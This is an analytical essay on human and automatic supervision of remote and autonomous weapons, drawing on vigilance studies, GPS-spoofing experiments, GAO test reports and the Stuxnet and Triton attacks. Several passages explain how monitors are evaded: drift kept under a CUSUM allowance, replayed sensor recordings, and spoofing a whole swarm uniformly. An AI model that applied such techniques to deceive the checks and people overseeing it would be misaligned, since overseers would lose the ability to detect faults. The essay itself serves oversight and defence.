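### What an operator can see

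The supervisor of a distant weapon usually sees its position on a map, its video, messages about things like fuel and ammunition, and a list of the objects it has labelled as targets. Timing can also suggest that something is wrong, for example if a weapon that normally confirms a command within a second now takes ten.

| What the operator sees | Possible sign of trouble | What could confirm it |
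|---|---|---|
| Position | The weapon leaves its permitted area | A friendly radar, or landmarks in the video |
| Video | A river appears where the map has none | A camera on another aircraft |
| Status messages | Ammunition falls although the operator saw no attack | Troops near the weapon |
| Target list | A label does not match the picture | Intelligence that arrives over a separate network |
| Timing | Replies come late or in the wrong order | A clock that the weapon cannot reset |

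Operators can most easily notice wrong behavior when a weapon has a narrow task, because they know what to expect. If a drone has to fly north along a fixed route, its operator can see that a turn to the south is wrong. But a drone that searches for missiles over a wide area is supposed to wander, and its operator does not know where the launchers are. A sudden turn could be a fault or the start of a legitimate attack. Operators can predict a weapon's correct behavior less precisely when the military leaves more decisions to the weapon.

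An enemy who controls the operator's screen and knows what the operator expects to see can show exactly that, so studying the screen more carefully won't help. Comparing the map with the video can expose a false navigation signal, because the camera still sends genuine pictures. But an intruder who has taken over the control station can make the map and the video agree, because both pass through the same computers. The operator then needs information from outside that system, such as a radio report from troops who can see the drone.

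The operator can also test the display by giving an order the enemy does not expect, such as pointing the camera at a particular bridge. An intruder replaying old video would then have to produce a convincing picture of the bridge within seconds. This makes deception harder, but only an operator who is already suspicious would think to try it.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Two rates describe how well a person or program monitors a weapon. The hit rate is the share of real problems that the monitor flags, and the rest are misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of properly working weapons that it flags. A monitor that reacts to every slight oddity will miss very little but raise many false alarms.

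Suppose, with invented numbers, that an enemy compromises one sortie in every 1,000, and that the monitor flags 90 percent of compromised sorties and 5 percent of sound ones. Over 1,000 sorties, the operator would receive about 51 alarms, and about 50 of them would be false.

If p is the share of sorties that an enemy compromises, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

chance that an alarm is real = (p × h) / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

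Here, the share of alarms that are real is 0.0009 / 0.05085, or about 1.8 percent. A perfect hit rate would raise it only to about 2 percent, because nearly all the alarms come from sound sorties, which far outnumber faulty ones. Reducing false alarms helps much more, but for half the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one sound sortie in 1,100.

An operator who investigates 50 alarms and finds nothing has good reason to expect nothing from the next one. Someone who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 98 percent of the time but would let through every attack the monitor detected. So even diligent, well-trained operators can come to ignore a fairly good monitor.

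An operator who obeyed every alarm would abandon about 55 sound sorties for each compromised one. That makes sense only if a compromised sortie does more than 55 times as much harm as abandoning a sound one. This may well be true of an armed drone on a routine patrol, since its crew can send another, but it is much less likely for a ship's gun when a missile is approaching, because stopping the gun by mistake could let the missile sink the ship.

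The right response to an alarm also depends on how active the enemy is. On the first day of a war, an enemy might compromise one sortie in ten. The same monitor would then flag 135 sorties in 1,000, and two-thirds of those alarms would be real. Operators who had learned to ignore alarms in quieter months would now usually be wrong to do so, and they couldn't tell this from the alarm itself. An enemy could encourage the habit by setting off false alarms beforehand.

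### Long watches and rare faults

People who monitor a weapon can become worse at noticing faults over time. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this problem after radar operators in the Second World War had trouble staying alert on long watches. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours. It normally advanced in equal steps, but occasionally made a double jump, which they had to report. They missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

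People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling airport X-rays. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. A hit rate measured in an exercise full of simulated attacks may therefore be much higher than the rate on a real patrol, where months can pass without an attack.

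When researchers had people search simulated internet traffic for signs of an attack, detection got worse over time and was worse when attacks were rarer. Drone crews seem likely to have similar trouble, since they often work shifts of up to eight hours during which little happens.

In *Vigilance and Automation*, Wohleber (2019) put 131 people in charge of several simulated drones. Wohleber points out that such operators have to switch between several tasks with help from automation. This variety might keep them more alert than Mackworth's participants, who watched a dial, but it also means they are often looking at something else when a fault begins.

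People who only watch a machine may lose track of what it is doing and so be slow to take over. Stutts (2020), in *Human Performance in Cyber-Vulnerable Highly Automated Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested people at a generic drone control station and found that they took significantly longer to respond to cyber events. Their accuracy also depended on how involved they were in the task. Participants with flying experience and those with video game experience did about equally well, and both groups did better than people with neither.

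### The Duke experiments

Researchers at Duke University have tested whether supervisors can identify drones that an enemy has misdirected with false navigation signals. *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019) proposed supporting automatic detection by having an operator compare the drone's camera view with its position on the map.

The team built a simulator in which one person supervises several drones, and recruited 36 volunteers aged 19 to 34. Each did an 18-minute session with three drones and another with six. They steered the drones around hazards and, when a drone reached a target, counted the road intersections in its video. These tasks kept them busy, as a real mission would.

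Occasionally, a simulated attack turned a drone 30 to 60 degrees off course, and a warning appeared 10 to 20 seconds later. Each volunteer received 15 warnings over the two sessions, seven of them false. The volunteer could open the drone's camera view, compare it with the map, and then either dismiss the warning or take back control and send the drone home.

The volunteers correctly identified 78 percent of the real attacks and 84 percent of the false alarms. Their only preparation was a tutorial and a practice session, so trained operators might do better. In about a third of the sessions, the volunteer got every decision right, but twelve volunteers lost at least one drone to the simulated attackers.

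Roads were the most useful clue when participants compared the camera view with the map. *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, by Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, analysed 641 such comparisons from experiments with 36 participants. The participants relied on the pattern of roads in 59 percent of the comparisons and were wrong in 15 percent of those. When they used terrain, such as a coastline, or a distinctive building, they were wrong about 20 percent of the time. Their search strategy seems to have mattered less, since Zhu and colleagues identified two main strategies and found no significant difference in how often they led to correct detection.

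Volunteers who spent longer on the warnings got fewer of them right. Difficult comparisons take longer and are also more likely to go wrong, so this result does not mean that operators should hurry. It does suggest that extra time will not make up for featureless terrain.

These results are encouraging, but they show only that people can often confirm a suspicion that something else has raised, not whether supervisors notice attacks on their own. The volunteers knew from the warning which drone to check and when. The researchers deliberately left out the problem of declining vigilance and did not count failures to notice an attack without help.

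The attacks were also easy to see. People can distinguish directions that differ by about two degrees, and these drones turned by at least 30. Elfar and colleagues warn that a smart attacker can avoid automatic detection by making small deviations that add up. Operators would presumably find these harder to see too, at least until the drone was far off course. The simulator's video was also always genuine, which might not be true if an intruder had reached the control station.

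Just over half of the warnings were real, compared with 1.8 percent in the invented example. Applying the Duke volunteers' accuracy to that example gives a rough idea of what a human check could add. In 100,000 sorties, an enemy compromises 100, and the monitor raises 90 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones. Operators as accurate as the volunteers would confirm about 70 of the true alarms and 800 of the false ones, so about 8 percent of the sorties they stopped would be compromised.

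That is more than four times better than acting on every alarm, and it would save about 4,200 uncompromised sorties. But 30 of the 100 compromised sorties would get through instead of 10, and someone would have to make over 5,000 comparisons. The calculation also depends on operators staying as accurate when almost all alarms were false, and Wolfe's results make that doubtful.

### Choosing when to check

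Elfar and colleagues later designed software that plans where a drone should fly and when its operator should compare the camera view with the map. They treated the mission as a game between the drone and an attacker, who must push it only slightly off course at each step to avoid automatic detection. After several steps, the drone could be in many different places. A check is most useful if none of those places looks much like where the drone is supposed to be.

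In a simulated mission on a grid of 100 squares, checks became less reliable the further the drone flew without one. Under the worst possible attack, the plan needed more than four checks for the drone to have any chance of reaching the target. The software could make checks more reliable by sending the drone on a longer route past distinctive places.

The team estimated human accuracy partly from a survey in which people rated how alike pairs of places looked, so the estimates are predictions, not measurements of operators at work. In another test, people chose which of two pictures was less easily confused with the target. Some did no better than chance and said they had too little time to look at both pictures. Others felt they had enough time and favoured places on the route that the software rated safest.

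Scheduled checks have an advantage over checks prompted by suspicion, because the operator looks even when everything seems normal. They suit a long patrol over land much better than a ship's defence against missiles, where there may be no time for even one comparison. A drone over the open sea may have no landmarks to compare.

### Noticing without an alarm

In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) gave 30 student pilots false navigation data, without warning, on three short flights in a simulator of a small Cessna aircraft. On the first flight, the data led them towards the wrong airport near Fort Myers, Florida. On the second, it led them towards the wrong one of two parallel runways in bad weather. On the third, the displayed airspeed dropped to zero soon after take-off.

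The pilots took an average of 46.7 seconds to respond, with beginners averaging 52 seconds and the most experienced group 42. All of them seemed to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed, and even those who responded quickly did not always diagnose the problem correctly. The researchers estimated that the pilots spent about 71 percent of their instrument-viewing time looking at the main flight data, which the attack had falsified.

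The study's design may explain some of this. Two of the flights included a false airspeed, which an aircraft normally measures from air pressure, not GPS, so the pilots could reasonably guess that an instrument was broken. The simulator also could not falsify the moving map, so on the first flight a screen in front of the pilot showed the aircraft's true position. That probably made the attack easier to detect than a real one. But Durieux and colleagues left out air traffic controllers and automatic warnings, either of which could have helped the pilots.

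A supervisor may not need the right diagnosis to stop a weapon, but in the earlier launcher example, taking 47 seconds instead of 25 would let the faulty launcher fire five missiles instead of three. The student pilots also had fewer distractions than a supervisor of several weapons would, because each flew a single aircraft for at most 15 minutes.

### When faults are routine

The best evidence from real weapons comes from tests in which the Pentagon's own specialists attacked systems still under development. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviews tests from 2012 to 2017. The testers found serious weaknesses in nearly every weapon and took control of these systems, largely without anyone noticing.

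One test team worked inside a weapon system for several weeks undetected. Another team deliberately made no attempt to hide, and the operators still did not discover it. One team rebooted the system, leaving it briefly unable to carry out its mission. The operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal for that system.

 They did compare what they saw with an expectation, but experience had taught them to expect crashes.

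Alarms did not necessarily help. One weapon's intrusion detection software correctly identified the testers' activity, but its warning was always "red", so the operators had stopped paying attention to it. In another case, the system's logs recorded the testers' activity, but nobody read them.

One test team took over the operators' terminals and could see what the operators saw, disrupt the system and watch how they reacted. Another team made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue, though a real attacker would have no reason to be so obvious.

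Operators who did learn of an attack could not always stop it. In one test, they noticed the intrusion attempts and tried to block them, but the testers easily got around the block. In another, they needed outside help to restore the weapon.

GAO did not identify the weapons or calculate how often operators missed an attack, and it warns that each example comes from one system and doesn't apply to all systems. Developers may have fixed some of the weaknesses before the weapons entered service. Some officials responsible for the weapons objected that testers received more information than an enemy would have. People on the testing side replied that a real enemy could spend months or years on an attack, while most tests last a few days to a few weeks.

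The tests are therefore much better evidence of how operators miss attacks than of how often they do. They also suggest that reliability affects security. If ordinary faults often make a weapon crash, an enemy can make an attack look like another crash, so fixing those faults makes attacks easier to notice.

### More weapons for each operator

Militaries want one person to supervise many weapons, partly because operators are expensive to train. Without alarms, that person has to look at each weapon in turn. In the table, we assume that each look takes 15 seconds and that a fault can begin at any moment.

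| Weapons per operator | Time between looks at the same weapon | Average wait before the operator looks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45 seconds | About 22 seconds |
| 6 | 90 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 20 | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 50 | 12.5 minutes | About 6 minutes |

With 20 weapons, the average wait equals the time the faulty launcher needs to fire all 16 of its missiles. Supervision would then prevent very little of the damage, even if the operator recognized every fault as soon as they saw it.

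Alarms can help by directing the operator to the right weapon. In the Duke study, doubling the number of drones from three to six had no significant effect on how often the volunteers judged warnings correctly. But their drones suffered more than three times as much damage from hazards in the session with six. The volunteers apparently kept up with the warnings and had less time for steering.

Six drones is still a small number. If a monitor wrongly flags 5 percent of flights, an operator with 50 weapons in the air will get two or three false alarms per round. A real alarm may arrive while the operator is busy with a false one, and an enemy who can trigger false alarms could cause this deliberately.

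The drones in a swarm adjust their movements to one another, so a supervisor cannot know in advance what any one of them should be doing. The supervisor can instead watch the whole group, for example whether it stays inside its boundary, how many drones are reporting and how fast they are attacking. This would clearly reveal a flaw that affects every drone, but it might not reveal one stray drone among 200, which can still attack the wrong target.

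### Automatic anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector is a program that checks for unexpected behaviour. It can monitor every weapon at once without tiring. *Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors* (2025) compares several kinds for small drones, including statistical tests and programs that learn from examples. The learning programs it tests use residues, the differences between the drone's sensor readings and the predictions of a flight model.

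One of the statistical tests, called CUSUM, adds up differences over time. A simple version works like this:

new total = old total + difference − allowance

If the result is negative, the program sets it to zero. The allowance keeps ordinary noise from building up. The program raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit.

Suppose the allowance is 1 metre per second and the limit is 20 metres. If false signals shift the drone's calculated position by 3 metres a second, the total grows by 2 metres a second and the alarm sounds after 10 seconds, when the drone is 30 metres from where it should be. But with the drift of half a metre a second described earlier, the total never rises above zero, and the error can reach 600 metres without setting off the alarm.

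A smaller allowance would catch this slow drift, but ordinary sensor noise would set off more false alarms. Engineers can reduce this trade-off by giving the detector better information. For example, researchers have developed software that compares a drone's camera pictures with satellite images, as the Duke volunteers did by eye. The software measures the total error instead of the change from one second to the next, so a slow drift cannot stay hidden indefinitely.

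Drones in a swarm can also check one another. If one drone's reported position does not fit the distances its neighbours measure, the others can treat it as suspect. This check fails if an enemy shifts every drone's calculated position by the same amount. Two drones 200 metres apart will still appear to be 200 metres apart if false signals move both 600 metres east on the map. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) describes a "structural blind spot" in swarms and proposes defences based on absolute anchors. A recognizable bridge could serve as an anchor because its position does not depend on what the drones report.

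A fully autonomous weapon can carry the same detectors as a supervised one and react to an alarm in a fraction of a second, without a data link. But nobody can look at the video and decide that an alarm is false, so the designers have to choose beforehand between a sensitive detector, which makes the weapon abandon many sound missions, and a tolerant one, which misses more attacks. With a supervisor, they can choose the sensitive detector and leave the doubtful cases to a person, provided that there are few enough alarms and enough time to check them.

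Detectors can also fail along with the weapon. If the detector runs on the same computer as the targeting software, malware that takes over the computer may be able to silence it. A separate computer with its own sensors is harder to compromise, but it adds weight and cost, and a flaw in a component that both computers share could still disable them.

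## What automated industrial plants show

The closest large body of experience to supervised weapons comes from refineries, chemical works and power stations. Computers control the process while a few people watch from a control room, and most shifts pass without anything dangerous happening. If the computers go wrong, the process continues until someone or something stops it. Engineers at these plants have long had to deal with safeguards that can fail along with the equipment they protect.

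Plants are also attacked deliberately. This became widely known after 2010, when a Belarusian antivirus company found Stuxnet, malware built to damage machinery at an Iranian nuclear site.

### The jobs that operators keep

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automating a plant can make its operators' work harder. The paper is mainly about process industries such as chemicals, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

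Designers often regard operators as unreliable and try to replace them. But designers can automate only the tasks they know how to program, so operators are left with the rest, usually checking that the automatic system is working and taking over when it isn't.

Taking over is difficult partly because skills fade without practice. When experienced operators adjust a process by hand, they make few changes and it moves smoothly to the new level. Beginners overcorrect, and the process swings around the target. Bainbridge points out that a skilled operator who has spent a long time only watching may have become a beginner again. When an operator has to take over, the process is also probably behaving oddly and needs unusual actions.

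Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Those who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before they took over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act at once can't do this. A supervisor who turns to one of twenty drones because of an alarm can't either, and may have only seconds to catch up.

Bainbridge cites Mackworth's work to argue that people can't watch an automated plant effectively for long. Plants therefore need automatic alarms. Someone then has to notice if the alarms stop working, and operators who have seen them work for years are unlikely to check. Some managers make operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

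Bainbridge's most serious objection is that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to check its work. She calls this "an impossible task", because the computer may weigh more factors than the operator can, and much faster, so the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Suppose an army uses a classifier because it recognizes vehicles better than soldiers do. If the classifier and the supervisor disagree about a lorry, the army's reason for using the classifier is also a reason to think the supervisor is wrong.

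Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a cooling pipe slowly clogs, the control system may keep opening a valve to maintain the flow. The temperature stays normal until the valve is fully open, then rises quickly. An autopilot that keeps correcting for a damaged wing could similarly hide the damage from a drone's operator. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems monitor for unusual corrections and fail obviously.

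She argues from other people's studies and doesn't measure how often operators fail. She adds that designers' errors can be a major source of trouble, but that people who have collected figures on them are reluctant to publish. Nearly thirty years later, *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three fields that depend on complex technology to identify where the ironies persist.

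Bainbridge did not recommend removing the operator despite these problems. She thought the most successful automatic systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely practise. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that is too risky, having them practise on a simulator. Simulators can prepare operators only for faults that someone has anticipated, so the training should also teach general problem-solving.

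### Layers of protection

Plants rely on automatic safeguards as well as operators. In a tank where a chemical reaction gives off heat, for example, the control system adjusts the cooling to keep the pressure normal. If the pressure rises anyway, an alarm sounds and an operator can cut off the supply of chemicals. If it keeps rising, a separate safety system, with its own sensors and computer, shuts the process down without waiting for anyone. Finally, the tank may have a relief valve that a spring holds closed until the pressure pushes it open.

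Engineers can estimate how much protection these layers give by multiplying the chances that each one fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the control system develops a dangerous fault 0.1 times a year, or once every ten years. The operator fails to stop it 1 time in 10, and the safety system fails 1 time in 100. Leaving out the relief valve:

accidents per year = faults per year × chance the operator fails × chance the safety system fails

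This gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year, or one every 10,000 years. The table shows what happens if an attacker defeats one or both of these layers.

| Situation | Operator fails | Safety system fails | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.0001 |
| Attacker falsifies the operator's display | Always | 1 in 100 | 0.001 |
| Attacker disables the safety system | 1 in 10 | Always | 0.01 |
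| Attacker does both | Always | Always | 0.1 |

Falsifying the display raises the accident rate tenfold, because the plant is then no safer than if nobody were in the control room. It may be less safe, since an operator who believes a false reading may shut off something that is working. Disabling the safety system raises the rate a hundredfold, because that system is more reliable than the operator at preventing accidents.

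The table still assumes that faults arise by chance, but an attacker who has defeated both layers can cause a fault the same day instead of waiting ten years for one. If the attacker causes a fault after falsifying only the display, the safety system will still prevent an accident 99 times in 100.

Multiplying the chances also assumes that the layers fail independently. Suppose that one fault in 1,000 disables both the alarm and the safety system, perhaps because they share a power supply. The accident rate then doubles, from 0.0001 to about 0.0002 a year:

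0.1 × (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0002

Better operators would now help less than before. If training halved their failure rate to 1 in 20, the accident rate would fall only to about 0.00015, because skill doesn't help when a fault also silences the alarm. Giving the safety system its own power supply would prevent more accidents than the training.

### Why engineers expect so little of operators

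In calculations like this one, engineers often assume that an operator who has to respond to an alarm will fail about one time in ten. Even a very capable operator may fail that often, because the figure covers everything that can go wrong between the fault and the correction, including a broken alarm, a confusing display and too little time.

The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994, and the fires that followed, illustrate several of these problems. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, investigated and listed the failings in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. One control valve was shut although the control system showed it as open. The screens did not give operators the overview of the process they needed. So many alarms went off in the emergency that the operators became less effective.

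A flood of alarms can overwhelm even people who work quickly. If an alarm sounds every 5 seconds and an operator needs 20 seconds to read, understand and act on each one, then after 10 minutes the operator has dealt with 30 of 120 alarms. The important one may be among the other 90. Each alarm might have been useful alone, but a single fault that spreads through a plant can set off hundreds.

Nobody was attacking the refinery, but the display that showed a shut valve as open had the same effect as a forged reading. An operator who trusted it would have looked for the problem somewhere else. A faulty instrument can therefore make an operator useless against a particular fault, just as an attacker can.

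Milford Haven supports the view that people in a control room may have little real control. But the Health and Safety Executive also lists among the causes poor maintenance and a change to the plant whose consequences nobody had assessed. As with the British Tornado in 2003, many of the causes were in place before the operators had to decide anything. The operators' limited control also doesn't explain everything that went wrong during the emergency, since people tried to keep the unit running when they could and should have shut it down.

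### Stuxnet

Stuxnet shows what a skilled attacker can do to operators who depend on their screens. It almost certainly targeted Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, which uses thousands of centrifuges to spin uranium gas at very high speed.

The centrifuges were an old and unreliable design. Iran kept the plant going with a protection system that cut off any centrifuge that began to vibrate, so that staff could replace it while the others ran. If this made the gas pressure too high, exhaust valves released some of the gas. The operators' screens normally showed some grey dots, each marking a centrifuge that the system had cut off.

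*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two very different versions of the malware. The earlier one, which somebody submitted to an online virus-scanning service in 2007 without anyone recognizing it, attacked the protection system. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure build up. To the operators, the plant would have appeared to be running normally.

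Software that relied on the same readings also received false data. The recording would have gone to any alarm program, and it did go to the plant's legitimate control program, which kept running but no longer controlled anything. The exhaust valves stayed shut. Langner thinks, though he is not certain, that the malware changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that the valve controllers read any pressure as normal.

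The operators, alarms, control program and pressure-release system at Natanz all depended on signals that one infected controller could falsify, so a single attack defeated them together. The exhaust valves opened only on a computer's command, unlike a spring-loaded relief valve, which doesn't depend on a reading that an attacker could falsify.

The later version, which the attackers introduced in 2009, changed the speed of the centrifuges. It was meant to raise their speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions a minute for 15 minutes, then, about a month later, slow them almost to a stop and speed them up again over 50 minutes. Langner found that it simply suspended the normal control program, so the speed readings stopped updating. Because the speed was supposed to be constant, a frozen reading looked right. Many accounts instead say that this version replayed recorded readings too.

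The staff had one source of information that the malware could not alter, the noise of the centrifuges. Langner thinks they could have heard 164 or more centrifuges slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their protective headsets in the hall. But the change may have been less dramatic than he suggests. According to Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, the machines may have slowed so gradually that they lost less than a fifth of their speed before the attack ended.

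How much damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. Albright and colleagues estimate from international inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The plant then had at most 8,692 installed, and officials close to the inspectors said up to 10 percent, or about 870, might fail in a normal year. Losing 1,000 over a few months was unusual, but perhaps not unusual enough to point to an attack. Albright and colleagues consider Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but could not confirm it, and Langner also accepts that the problems may have had another cause.

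Outside experts with the malware's code and the inspectors' figures could not be sure that it had worked, so the plant's operators had little chance of noticing it. They had no reason to suspect malware, and centrifuges often broke anyway. American weapon testers had a similar advantage when operators were used to unexplained crashes.

Stuxnet is poor evidence that supervision lets attackers in. The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, and the malware probably travelled on removable drives. Langner thinks the earlier version entered through the portable computers that engineers use to program the plant's controllers, or through a file that someone carried in. The malware did its damage in the controllers, not in the operators' displays. A plant without operators would still need engineers to program its controllers, much as a fully autonomous weapon needs someone to load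 its mission data.

### Triton

A separate safety system is supposed to work even if an attacker has taken over the control system and deceived the operators, but in 2017 hackers attacked the safety system itself.

Attackers used malware known as Triton against a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia, according to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022). The refinery's safety system, made by the French company Schneider Electric, could halt the process if conditions became dangerous. Triton altered the software inside the safety system's controllers. The FBI says it was designed to make physical safety systems stop working or work unsafely, and compares its potential impact to the blackouts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, which followed cyberattacks attributed to Russia.

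The *Case Study* explains that the refinery's safety controllers check their own code, and that a failed check in August 2017 triggered a safe shutdown. The company then investigated and found the malware. SecurityWeek reports that the attack caused two emergency shutdowns, which suggests that nobody removed the malware after the first.

The US Justice Department has charged Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at an institute linked to Russia's defence ministry, with hacking the refinery between May and September 2017. The indictment, which no court has tested, describes techniques meant to enable physical damage "with potentially catastrophic effects". The refinery handled sulphur (Fortune, 2022), so an accident there could have been very serious.

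The earlier version of Stuxnet attacked the protection system at Natanz about a decade before Triton. Triton is still sometimes described as the first malware aimed at a safety system, which depends on what counts as a safety system. The protection system at Natanz kept working with false readings, while the controllers that Triton attacked at the Saudi refinery triggered a shutdown when a check failed.

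The refinery may also have been lucky. The attackers presumably did not want to shut it down and reveal themselves, so the failed check was probably their mistake. Better-written malware might have passed the check and stayed in place until a dangerous fault occurred, leaving only the operators and the relief valves to contain the fault. A safety system gives less protection if an enemy can reprogram it, even if the plant's design shows it as separate.

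### Independent checks

At Milford Haven and Natanz, people were present but had the wrong information. At the Saudi refinery, an automatic check responded first, without anyone having to notice a problem. These cases suggest that a safeguard's independence matters more than whether a person is involved.

A plant operator's second source of information can be a gauge wired directly to the tank or a colleague who can walk over and look at the valve. Bainbridge mentions a proposal to show the main measurements on directly wired displays and use computer displays only for detail, so that operators would still have the basic facts if the computers failed.

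It is hard to keep a check independent of the weapon it monitors, whether the check is a human supervisor or an automatic system. An enemy may corrupt everything a supervisor sees, or disable a fully autonomous weapon's automatic check, as the Triton attackers tried to do with the refinery's safety system.

The calculation above suggests that removing an operator who succeeds nine times in ten makes accidents from ordinary faults about ten times as frequent, but makes no difference when an attacker controls the display. How much a military loses by removing its supervisors therefore depends on whether it expects ordinary faults or such attacks more often, and on how well the weapon's other safeguards work without supervisors.

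### Recovering from a failure

People seem to be better at diagnosing and fixing a problem than at catching it as it begins. Bainbridge concludes that people can be "impressive problem solvers" but are less effective under time pressure. At the Saudi refinery, a machine stopped the process, but people had to find out why the check had failed.

Natanz offers weaker support. Its staff were used to replacing broken centrifuges quickly, and they may have kept the plant running through an attack they did not understand. Albright and colleagues found that output of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, when many centrifuges were out of use. But output remained far below what the machines were designed to achieve. In August 2010 six groups of centrifuges in the worst-affected part of the plant were still out of action, and in November Iran briefly stopped all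 enrichment without giving a reason.

A military needs the same kind of work after a weapon attacks the wrong target. Someone has to establish whether a bug or an enemy caused the error, decide whether to ground the other weapons of that type, and repair the software. These people need a record of the weapon's sensor data and actions, but they don't necessarily need to have watched it live. The need for good recovery is therefore a reason to keep people involved with a weapon, though not always a reason to keep them on the loop.

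The ability to recover is much less reassuring with weapons than with centrifuges, because Iran could replace a broken centrifuge from stock. Recovery after an unintended engagement may prevent another one, but it cannot undo the first.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Most plants have a safe state, a condition in which they do no further harm. An operator who doesn't understand what is happening can shut the process down and investigate afterwards. The usual consequence is lost production, which is why plant designers can use safety systems that stop everything at the first sign of trouble.

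Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown when it is simple and cheap. Her example of a system that must be stabilized instead is an aircraft in flight. Many weapons resemble the aircraft. A drone that holds fire still has to fly somewhere. A ship's gun can stop firing completely, but an incoming missile may then kill the crew.

An enemy may also want the weapon to stop. At the Saudi refinery, the shutdown presumably exposed the attackers before they got what they wanted, but hackers who forced an air-defence battery to shut down just before an air raid would have achieved their aim. Stopping whenever a check fails therefore protects a weapon against attackers who want to misuse it, but helps those who want to disable it.

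The physics of industrial plants is also well understood. Engineers know roughly what pressure a tank can withstand, so a simple sensor can trigger a shutdown at a fixed limit. A weapon can have similar limits on where it goes, how long it operates and how many shots it fires. But no simple sensor can detect whether a lorry carries missiles or medicine, so that judgement, which is the most important one, is also the hardest to give to a simple, separate device.

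A refinery stays in one place, and its staff may run the same process for years, so engineers have some basis for estimating how often a fault will occur. An army, however, may send a weapon to a country where nobody has tested it, against an enemy who changes tactics every few weeks. A fault rate from peacetime exercises might be badly wrong there.

Weapons may be easier to attack in large numbers than industrial plants, because militaries buy thousands of identical weapons and an enemy may need to study only one. Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of a single plant, Natanz. Langner notes that the early version fitted Natanz so closely that a change in the number of centrifuges per group would have made it useless. He warns, however, that attackers can reuse Stuxnet's general methods against other plants.

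Plant operators are also usually on site, where they can listen to the machinery, close a valve by hand or cut the power. The supervisor of a distant drone can't do any of these things, and so may be even easier to deceive than the staff at Natanz were.

The biggest difference is the time available to respond. Bainbridge thinks people can shut down a process by hand if it can be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening. When a failure can do its damage within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost. If engineers can't build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argues that they should not build the plant. A slow patrol drone might meet her condition for human control. A gun that has to fire at a missile within seconds would not. If its automatic response couldn't be made reliable, a navy following her advice would do without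 the gun, but this would leave its ships exposed to the missile.

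## How the answer changes with dependence on communications

The supervisor of a distant drone can act only through its data link, so the value of supervision depends on how often the link works and what the drone does when the link fails.

### How supervision degrades

A link can get worse in several ways before it fails, including by delay. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel from a drone up to a high-orbit communications satellite and down to a control station, and the reply takes just as long. Relays and video processing add further delay.

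A communications delay of a second or two makes little difference when the operator needs 25 seconds to notice a fault and stop the weapon. The faulty launcher in the earlier example, which fires at a wrong target every 10 seconds, would still fire three missiles before the operator stopped it. With a delay of 10 seconds in each direction, the operator would need 45 seconds and the launcher would fire five missiles.

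Even a short communications delay can make it impossible to divert a weapon at the last moment. The American weapons officer who steered a weapon away from a church in the Kosovo war made that decision with three seconds left. If the picture had taken two seconds to reach him and his command two seconds to travel back, the command would have arrived one second after impact.

Another problem is narrow bandwidth, when the link can carry only a little data each second. Suppose distance or interference cuts a link to 10,000 bits a second. A 100-byte status message or a stop command still gets through in less than a tenth of a second, but a 50-kilobyte still picture takes 40 seconds, and live video is impossible. The operator can still stop the weapon but has lost the pictures that might have shown a reason to. The operator must then rely mostly on the weapon's own position reports and target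 labels, which will be wrong if its navigation or classifier is wrong.

Links also drop out briefly, for example when a hill blocks the signal, so the weapon's software needs a rule for how long a silence counts as a lost link. Suppose the control station sends a signal every second, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of not arriving. A drone that declares the link lost after three missed signals in a row would do so by chance about once every 18 minutes, while one that waits for five would do so about once every 31 hours. If jamming raises the chance to 1 in 2, even the drone that waits for five will declare the link lost about once a minute. A longer wait makes these false alarms rarer, but it also gives a faulty weapon more time to act with nobody able to stop it.

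When the link fails completely, the operator can no longer see a live view or send a stop command. The weapon's next actions depend on its lost-link behaviour, which is what the designers or the crew programmed it to do in that situation.

### Four lost-link behaviours

The most cautious option is for the weapon to hold fire. It then cannot attack the wrong target while nobody is watching, provided that the fault or attack has not also disabled the software that holds its fire. However, it also stops doing its job, which matters much more for a ship's gun than for a patrol drone.

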